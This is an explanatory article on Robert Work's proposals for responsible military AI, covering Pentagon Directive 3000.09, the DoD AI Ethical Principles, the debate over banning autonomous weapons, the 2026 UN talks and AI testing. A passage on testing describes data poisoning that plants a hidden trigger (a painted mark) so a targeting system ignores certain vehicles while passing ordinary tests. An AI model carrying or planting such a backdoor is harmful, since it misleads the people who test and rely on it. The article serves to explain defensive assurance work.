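# Robert Work on responsible military AI, ethical principles and AI assurance

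## Robert Work and the Pentagon's rules for military AI

Robert O. Work is a former US deputy secretary of defense and one of the best-known American advocates of military artificial intelligence. He wants armed forces to adopt AI quickly, but with humans responsible for every decision to use force and with trust in the machines based on testing. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, has its own rules on military AI. The most important are Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapon systems that dates from 2012, and the DoD AI Ethical Principles, five short statements from 2020. Work wrote neither, and his own proposals are easiest to understand as an attempt to fill in what the principles leave open.

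Work served 27 years in the Marine Corps, was under secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, and then ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that has published much of his writing on autonomy. As deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, he was the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian. Shortly before he left, he founded Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video that human analysts had no time to watch. He later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which issued its final report in March 2021. The NSCAI could only make recommendations, and its reports give the joint view of its members, which may differ from Work's own on some points.

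He also has business interests in the field. Work joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon in 2017 and remained a director after its merger with United Technologies in 2020. He has also sat on the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, which sells AI to defense and other government customers. Firms like these stand to gain if the Pentagon buys more AI and more autonomous weapons. His ties to them are a reason to check his arguments against evidence from people without such a stake, but not a reason to dismiss what he says.

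### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, one of Work's predecessors as deputy secretary, issued the directive in November 2012. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) contains only one change from Work's time in office, an administrative amendment in May 2017. The policy applies only to the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. It also excludes some of the Pentagon's own systems, including cyber weapons, mines and unarmed platforms.

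The directive classifies weapons by who chooses the target, regardless of how advanced the machine is. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once an operator has switched it on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected, though it may track and rank candidates, time the shot and home in by itself. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A missile that homes by itself on a formation an officer has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous. The same missile would be autonomous if it were ordered to find and hit any tank of a certain model, because a tank model is not a discrete group.

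Public debate more often refers to a human "in the loop" or "on the loop." A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person to act before it continues, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop" and "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons to "on the loop." Although the operator can stop an attack, the directive still counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because the operator need not have chosen the target.

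In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the human choice of target lapsed when the formation broke up. The classification also depends as much on how a force uses a weapon as on its engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on each target, so it is used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

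The central rule is that designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the conditions in which the weapon will be used and decide to deploy it, after which the weapon may act by itself. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot, although many readers have thought it does. The policy also does not require a human on the loop, since operator-supervised weapons are only one kind of autonomous weapon it allows. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

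How much human judgment is appropriate depends on the case. A 2018 US government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A practical reason for this is that a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while a patrol over a town may have hours. But this flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a design allows too little human judgment.

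The policy is enforced through a senior review. Two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the weapon is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator for more input. They also check the testing plans in the first review and the test results in the second. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

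Some weapons are exempt from the review, and it can also be waived. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, although the Congressional Research Service's primer describes the review as covering some of them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones are also exempt if they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people), as are non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act against materiel. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary, who holds Work's old post, can waive the review. A separate legal review under the law of war would still apply because another directive requires it (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*). Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit the waivers. Congress has since added some oversight by requiring the Pentagon to notify it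 of any waiver and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

A weapon that passes does not have to be free of error. The directive's stated aim is to minimize failures that could lead to an unintended engagement, meaning a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It defines "minimize" as reducing such engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and the definition expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive does not give a numerical threshold for "acceptable".

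### The revisions of 2023 and 2026

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version in January 2023. It kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and the structure of the senior review. It added a working group to advise the reviewers, gave duties to the Pentagon's new chief digital and AI officer, and required any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles. Reviewers must now verify that there is a plan to meet the principles before development begins, and that the AI is consistent with them before the weapon is fielded.

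Accounts of how much the revision changed differ in emphasis. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, presented it as the first major update since 2012 in *NOTEWORTHY*, a CNAS commentary (Scharre, 2023). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The revision was partly meant to correct a misreading inside the Pentagon, where, according to Lawfare, some leaders had treated the review as a barrier to autonomous weapons of any sort. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the clearer procedure made approval easier. Mary Wareham, who campaigns for a ban on such weapons at Human Rights Watch, told the outlet, "It's not a policy of self-restraint." The text supports her, since the directive sets conditions for building autonomous weapons but doesn't forbid any class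 of them.

Another revision is now due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review of it every year. No new text had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one the public can read. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still described the existing senior review as the one in force. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without publishing the changes, since the law requires it only to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days.

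The memorandum gives some hints about the next directive. It calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, but also for rigorous testing, and it leaves commanders accountable for the legal use of AI. It does not mention the five ethical principles, though its requirement that AI systems be reliable and controllable partly overlaps with them. Its discussion of bias concerns "ideological bias". It is unclear whether the next directive will keep the link to the principles. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks to American and allied troops if a hurried revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

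Outside analysts have been more concerned with definitions. Just Security wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software which selects targets and directs other weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. On that view, a definition limited to the drone leaves out the software where the decision to strike will increasingly be made. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with the forces that the directive will govern. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new command for unmanned and autonomous systems.

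### The five ethical principles

The DoD AI Ethical Principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the defense secretary that Schmidt also chaired. The board spent 15 months consulting the public and AI experts in industry, government and universities, and gave its proposal to Defense Secretary Mark Esper in October 2019. Esper signed the memorandum adopting the principles on 21 February 2020, and the Pentagon announced them three days later. In the U.S. Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, Esper presented them as part of a push to accelerate AI adoption.

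Under the Pentagon's principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that Pentagon personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. "Equitable" means that the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. "Governable" means that engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves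 in unintended ways. The principles do not specify whether a person or the system itself should do the deactivating.

Work had no official role in this, since he had left the Pentagon in 2017, about a year before the board began its consultation, but he lent support from outside. In November 2019, while the proposal was awaiting Esper's decision, the NSCAI argued in an interim report that ethics and strategic necessity were compatible, and Work supported the report as vice chair. The wording was the commission's, but the same idea recurs in his own later writing.

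In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Work observed that the five principles are high-level and do not specify how to use autonomous functions in combat. They apply to both combat and non-combat uses, from missiles to maintenance software. They require a commander with a drone that can choose its own targets to show appropriate judgment and care, but do not establish when she may let it choose. Directive 3000.09 is of limited help, because most of its detail concerns design, testing and approval. For the use of weapons, it requires "appropriate care" and compliance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. To fill this gap, Work proposed seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions in battle.

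## Work's case for autonomous weapons under human responsibility, and the case for a ban

Work set out the seven principles in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Scharre and Horowitz, who led the work on the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09, both commented on his draft. Work hoped the principles would become a basis for international norms as well as Pentagon guidance. They cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. In shortened form, they are:

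1. A responsible human chain of command must guide and oversee any use of these weapons, and must set the objectives, the rules of engagement and the limits.
2. Only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill people. Switching on an autonomous weapon counts as such a decision.
3. Humans can never transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine. It is people who must comply with the law of war, including distinction (telling military targets from civilians), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precautions in attack.
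4. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. This includes how the weapon should perform, what the target is and whether civilians are nearby.
5. Once a human has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorized limits that include area and time.
6. An attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if the weapon's choice of target is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Having a human in the loop or on the loop is optional.
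7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon may be performing abnormally or breaking the rules. There must be an investigation of any unintended engagement against noncombatants.

They share the idea that human judgment belongs at the start of an attack. In Work's view, a person exercises the "appropriate" judgment that the directive requires by deciding to begin the attack, and need not exercise it again at each step. He accepts that designers can add later points at which an operator reviews the weapon's progress and may stop it, where this is feasible and useful. But he considers a blanket requirement for live supervision unrealistic.

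Work's main example is the CBU-105, a dispenser that steers itself over a group of armored vehicles and releases 40 submunitions, or "skeets." Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle and attack it. Together they can cover about 1,500 by 500 feet. Only seconds pass between release and attack, so requiring a human in the loop would mean having 40 operators, each watching one skeet and permitting or aborting its strike. Work adds that nobody has applied such a standard even to unguided bombs. He fears that commanders who couldn't meet it would go back to less precise weapons and do more harm to civilians.

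The arithmetic is sound, but the CBU-105 is a favorable example. An officer has already picked the group of vehicles, which is why the Pentagon classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, and little can change in a few seconds. The same argument is harder to make for a drone that searches a valley for an hour, because one operator with a radio link might well be able to supervise it and much can change in that time.

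### Evidence of restraint

Work also argues that the Pentagon has been cautious with weapons that choose their own targets. One of his examples is CAPTOR, a mine that the Navy fielded in 1979. It was anchored to the deep ocean floor, where it listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. In a war, it would have released a torpedo at a hostile submarine without further human decision. The risk of hitting the wrong target was very low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were.

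The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was riskier. Engineers developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. The tests went well, but by Work's account the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS because its leaders worried about unintended engagements, especially in larger search areas or on longer missions. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

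Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, repeats this explanation for LOCAAS but puts more weight on money. He thinks such weapons failed to spread in the 1980s and 1990s mainly because they cost too much for the benefit they offered. Commanders hesitated to use an expensive missile on a search that might find nothing. Both explanations can be true, but if cost was much of the reason for restraint, the record is weaker evidence of good judgment. Deveraux thinks AI and mass-produced small drones have now made such weapons worth their cost.

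### The hypothesis of fewer mistakes

Work bases his moral argument on human error. He cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half the civilian casualties American forces caused. Humans made most of those misidentifications. He reasons that if AI can identify targets more accurately, fewer civilians and friendly troops will die. At a public meeting of the NSCAI in January 2021, he said, "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*).

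"Hypothesis" is the right word. The Afghan figure comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses who studied more than 1,000 incidents. Work's main text refers to half of all casualties, but his footnote refers to half of the incidents, which is a different measure because the number of casualties varies from strike to strike. On either reading, the figure shows how often people made identification errors. It does not show that a machine would have done better in the same places, and better identification would not have prevented the other half.

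Work also mentions the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. He attributes the error to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That is possible, although the ship already carried Aegis, one of the most automated air defense systems of its time.

Work describes eight decades of safe and reliable use, but this longer combat record doesn't settle the question either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there were no civilians and almost always under live supervision. Good results in those conditions are weak evidence of how such weapons would perform in a town.

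The most disputed recent case is a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. American forces were using Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Work had founded, and it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and nobody has publicly established what part AI played, if any.

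If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, the Minab strike suggests a limit to Work's hypothesis. A weapon that finds its assigned building perfectly will still kill the wrong people if the information about that building is out of date. The strike is not a direct test of the hypothesis, because Maven helps people choose targets and is not itself an autonomous weapon.

### AI that advises commanders

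Work has worried more about AI that advises people than about AI in individual weapons. In 2019, at a conference at Johns Hopkins University, he described a Chinese command center in which software concluded that the Americans were about to attack and recommended striking first. He was even more alarmed by the prospect of an AI system in nuclear command and control that would launch when certain conditions were met. Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'* compares this to Perimeter, a Soviet system that, by some accounts, could automatically send a launch order if it detected nuclear blasts and could not reach the country's leaders.

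His seven principles do little to address this danger, because they require a human decision to attack, and in the Chinese example a human does decide, but on bad advice. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, the NSCAI urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The commission still wanted AI to assist with early warning and launch detection, so part of Work's worry would remain.

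In the same chapter, the commission made four judgments on autonomous weapons. It found that properly designed and tested weapons can comply with the law of war if a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It considered the Pentagon's existing procedures capable of ensuring that American weapons are safe, reliable and lawfully used, and saw little evidence that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures. It also opposed a global ban. These were the commission's collective findings. Work's own paper, published about two months after the final report, is somewhat more critical of the existing rules, which he called "not specific enough" on use in combat.

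Work had already gone further than the commission in opposing a ban. At the 2019 conference he called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots "unethical" and "immoral." He argued that the campaign was willing to accept more dead soldiers and civilians to prevent a weapon that did not exist and might never. He also thought its proposal was so broad that it would outlaw AI that helps human analysts and pilots find targets more precisely.

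Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, replied that the campaign wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, and that a preemptive ban was meant to take effect before the weapons existed. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who supports a ban, agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the greatest danger. He was more afraid of cheap drone swarms in the hands of terrorists or brutal regimes, and challenged Work to propose treaty language that would stop those swarms while allowing the uses Work favored. The seven principles do not meet that challenge, because they are addressed to commanders who want to follow the rules. The NSCAI recommended research on preventing the spread of such weapons but did not recommend treaty limits.

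### The case for a ban

The leading proposals would ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign, wants a treaty that prohibits weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The ICRC would prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and setting. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is wider than the Pentagon's and includes sensor-fuzed munitions like the skeets, but its proposal might still allow a CBU-105 aimed at tanks in an empty desert. The ICRC's position paper does not cover software that only supports human decisions, so Work's complaint about targeting aids does not apply to it.

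Part of the case for a ban concerns human dignity. Human Rights Watch argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that machines cannot understand the value of a human life, and that a weapon that selects people by algorithm reduces them to data points. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, made a similar point in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026): "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." Work's principle 3 is a partial reply, because a human still takes responsibility for the attack. But critics object that this human may never know which person the weapon will kill.

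One could defend Work more fully by arguing that saving lives matters more than how each person dies. An artillery shell cannot value human life either. The disagreement is about whether sorting people by sensor data is wrong in itself, which accuracy tests cannot resolve.

Human Rights Watch argues that proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military gain, requires human judgment, which machines lack. Work agrees that people must do the weighing, but the two sides disagree about whether a person can do it adequately before switching the weapon on.

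The ICRC gives the most detailed version of this objection. Once the weapon is activated, sensor readings trigger each strike, so the user cannot know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. To stay within the law, the user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That judgment must allow for foreseeable changes, such as a fighter surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, or troops leaving a building that was a lawful target only because they were using it. The ICRC concludes that users can make this judgment only under strict limits on the weapon and the surroundings in which it is used.

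Principle 4 comes close to this demand, since it requires enough information about the weapon, the target and any civilians nearby. Together with the limits on area and time in principle 5, it answers the demand well for skeets that strike within seconds, but much less completely for a weapon that searches 62 square miles. Work does not set a maximum area or duration, or a point at which information becomes too old to rely on. Principle 7 requires commanders to act if they learn that an attack may be breaking the law, but this helps only if they find out in time and can still stop the weapon, and Work leaves the means of doing so optional.

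Critics also doubt that anyone would be held accountable for a mistake. Human Rights Watch sees obstacles to convicting an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, and to suing the machine's developers. Stop Killer Robots told UN delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Work's principle 3 keeps people accountable, and his principle 7 calls for an investigation that considers causes from poor training to hacking. Such an investigation would help establish what went wrong, but not who should be held accountable. If investigators trace a death to inadequate testing, the commander who trusted the test results may be blameless, and the principles don't specify who is responsible instead. Hinds is closer to Work on this point than to Human Rights Watch, since she holds that the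 commander remains accountable under existing law.

Supporters of a treaty also argue that a government can change its own policy at will. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that a January Pentagon memo had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The published directive still contains the requirement. Work's principles would have the same weakness even if the Pentagon adopted them, because a later defense secretary could drop them.

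### Deveraux's rules for commanders

Deveraux's monograph, published in January 2026, shows that the gap Work identified still existed almost five years later. Deveraux borrows heavily from Work and shares his view that humans can be in control of a weapon without terminal supervision. Deveraux proposes rules under four headings: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

Under certification, one military organization would be responsible for the doctrine for autonomous weapons, and operators would have to earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions. Authority to launch would depend on the weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. A lawful attack planned by certified staff would then satisfy the standard of appropriate judgment.

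The restrictions would mostly be a planning checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could also forbid some targets outright, such as people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. For accountability, Deveraux proposes mandatory investigations and a mishap database like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation safety.

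These rules answer some questions Work left open, including who may launch which weapons, but they would not satisfy the ICRC. Deveraux concedes that allowing only easily distinguished targets, such as air defenses and tracked vehicles, could address the most pressing international concerns. He rejects the idea because it would make the weapons less useful, and prefers to leave most limits to commanders. He also accepts less certainty about targets when enemy forces are overwhelming a position, and considers some accidents inevitable. The monograph gives his own views and is not Pentagon policy.

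### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for specific bans and restrictions by 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that they renewed the appeal in August 2026, warning that machines were "dangerously close" to targeting humans autonomously. That month, the ICRC (2026) said an expert group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations but criticized its lack of a ban on weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to approve negotiations on a new protocol at the CCW's review conference in November.

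By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, NPR reported, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

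Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of bargaining from the viewpoint of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about 2:00 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

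The conference therefore agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. For now, the main point of agreement among CCW states is a set of non-binding principles from 2019, under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, much as in Work's principle 3. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Human Rights Watch has called for a forum that can decide by vote, which would remove the veto, but a treaty made there would bind only the countries that joined it.

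## Testing as the basis for trust in military AI

Without a binding treaty, each country decides for itself how reliable an autonomous weapon has to be. Work's approach relies mainly on testing to judge that reliability. Under his fifth principle, a weapon can finish an attack without further oversight once a person has started it. If the weapon is out of contact, nobody can notice a mistake and step in, so the commander has to decide whether to launch it based only on what people learned about it beforehand, and that decision is close to a guess if the evidence is poor.

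The Pentagon calls the process of gathering this evidence testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it works for its intended use. A drone might meet a specification to recognize 95 percent of tanks in open desert and still be useless in a forest. AI assurance is a broader term for all the evidence and procedures, including TEVV, that justify relying on a system for a given use.

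*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, takes the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, people need stronger grounds for confidence in a system when they depend on it more. By this logic, a weapon that finishes an attack alone needs better evidence than one that waits for a human. The commission left the people in charge of each system to judge how much confidence is enough, rather than setting a threshold.

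### Why AI is harder to test than ordinary software

In ordinary weapons software, programmers write the rules, so testers can check each requirement and trace a fault to a line of code. Many AI systems instead learn from examples. To recognize tanks, such a system adjusts a very large number of internal values until it sorts its training pictures correctly. Testers have no written rule for what a tank looks like, so they must infer from a limited number of trials how the system will handle new pictures.

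New pictures may differ from the training data, which engineers call distributional shift. A system that learned from clean tanks in sunshine may fail on muddy tanks in snow. The NSCAI called AI systems "brittle" at the edges of their competence and warned that those edges are hard to predict. People have limits too, but the commission thought there was less science to explain when and why AI fails.

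A change of setting can also make a system more dangerous without changing its error rates. Suppose a drone recognizes 99 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. On a test range with 100 of each, it would target 99 tanks and one civilian vehicle. In a district with 100 tanks and 9,900 civilian vehicles, it would target 99 tanks and 99 civilian vehicles, so half its targets would be civilian.

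Enemies will try to cause failures as well. In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. These examples could teach a system to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. The system would still pass ordinary tests because the testers wouldn't know to paint the mark. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also warns of attackers who tamper with a model while a customer downloads it.

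Test results also go out of date. CNAS (2024) points out that developers can update AI often and that some systems continue to learn after deployment. An update that corrects one error may introduce another, so earlier results no longer fully describe the system in use.

The NSCAI noted that components can fail in combination even when none of them has a fault. The operator is one of those components. A system's accuracy on a test range is little help in predicting how a tired soldier will act on its advice, so the commission wanted testers to measure how well the human and machine perform as a team.

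### What the NSCAI recommended

The commission wanted the same standards for AI that agencies buy as for AI they build. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), it presented its recommended practices as a way to put the Pentagon's five ethical principles into effect. The main ones are:

| Practice | What it involves | Principle it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing throughout a system's life | Test in realistic conditions before fielding, and again for new settings or tasks | Reliable |
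| Red-teaming | Have a team attack the system and try to make it break its rules | Reliable |
| Documentation | Record the training data and its origin, the intended uses, the test results and when to retest | Traceable |
| Monitoring after fielding | Check continuously whether performance has left acceptable limits | Governable |
| Fairness checks | Look for unwanted bias during development and use | Equitable |
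| Named responsibility | Identify who answers for each part of the system and who enforces the rules on its use | Responsible |

The commission's 2020 papers make most of these links explicitly. The link between monitoring and "governable" is an inference from that principle's wording.

Documentation could help establish who should answer for a mistake, a question Work's employment principles leave open. The NSCAI gave the example of a soldier whose AI-enabled weapon violates the law of war. Investigators should be able to reconstruct what happened from the system's records, which might show whether the soldier misused the weapon or the developer had ignored a known fault. The commission acknowledged that keeping such records would make AI systems more expensive.

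NSCAI also thought that existing test methods were inadequate. In July 2020, its *Second Quarter Recommendations* called for a common AI testing framework and for test beds, including virtual ones and ones for trying out commercial products. The final report went further and called for "an entirely new type of TEVV", with continuous testing and with ranges that combine live exercises and simulation. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, to provide standards, metrics and tools and to update them regularly.

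Some of this was still missing years later. CNAS (2025) urged the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. It also wanted testers to share case studies so they could build the kind of experience with AI that they already have with crewed aircraft. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This is a step toward what the commission wanted from NIST, but general grades for a model cannot replace testing a particular weapon in the conditions where soldiers will use it.

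### Work's red teams and AI advisers

Work argued for constant testing at a Pentagon news conference on 9 April 2021, five weeks after the final report came out. When a reporter asked how to build security into military data systems from the start, he replied, "We need to red-team the heck out of our databases," according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He wanted people to keep trying to break in and poison the data so that the Pentagon could find and fix the weaknesses. He expected constant red-teaming and TEVV to become routine, though he admitted that nobody had all the answers yet.

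His reasons were as much military as ethical. He pictured an AI-enabled cyberattack in which the enemy's AI was better at attacking than America's was at defending. On this view, a force that tests its systems thoroughly is more likely to win. But Work also complained at the briefing that the Pentagon was adopting AI too slowly, and such testing can delay a weapon that commanders want now.

Ten days later, he proposed that commanders at all levels have an AI adviser on their staff. His model was the staff judge advocate, the military lawyer who advises a commander on operations. USNI News' *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (2021) reported that the adviser would explain what might go wrong when a commander used AI to select targets, and raise concerns about harm to civilians and compliance with humanitarian law. Commanders would need to be familiar with AI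 but not experts in it.

This would make Work's fourth principle more realistic. That principle requires anyone who authorizes an attack to know how the weapon should perform, but few commanders could interpret a technical test report without help. An adviser could point out, for example, that the testers never tried the weapon in snow. Finding enough qualified people would be difficult. Work said at the same event that the armed forces didn't know how to score recruits' digital talent and had no career paths for people with these skills. An adviser can also do little once a weapon is out of contact, or when an operator has only seconds to act on a machine's recommendation.

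### The West Point experiment

Operators can rely too much on such recommendations, which is called automation bias, or reject them too readily, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. If that is right, Work's suggestion that better automation might have prevented the disaster is incomplete, because the crew would also have had to trust it.

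In May 2025, the researchers ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier nine-country survey, all aged 25 or younger with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

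Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and AI background, they estimate that the AI misled cadets 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

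The rates of algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but these figures are probably too high. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion in the cadets' 516 rounds, and the AI would have been right in about half of those rounds, or roughly 258. For that count to be right, cadets would have had to reject correct advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

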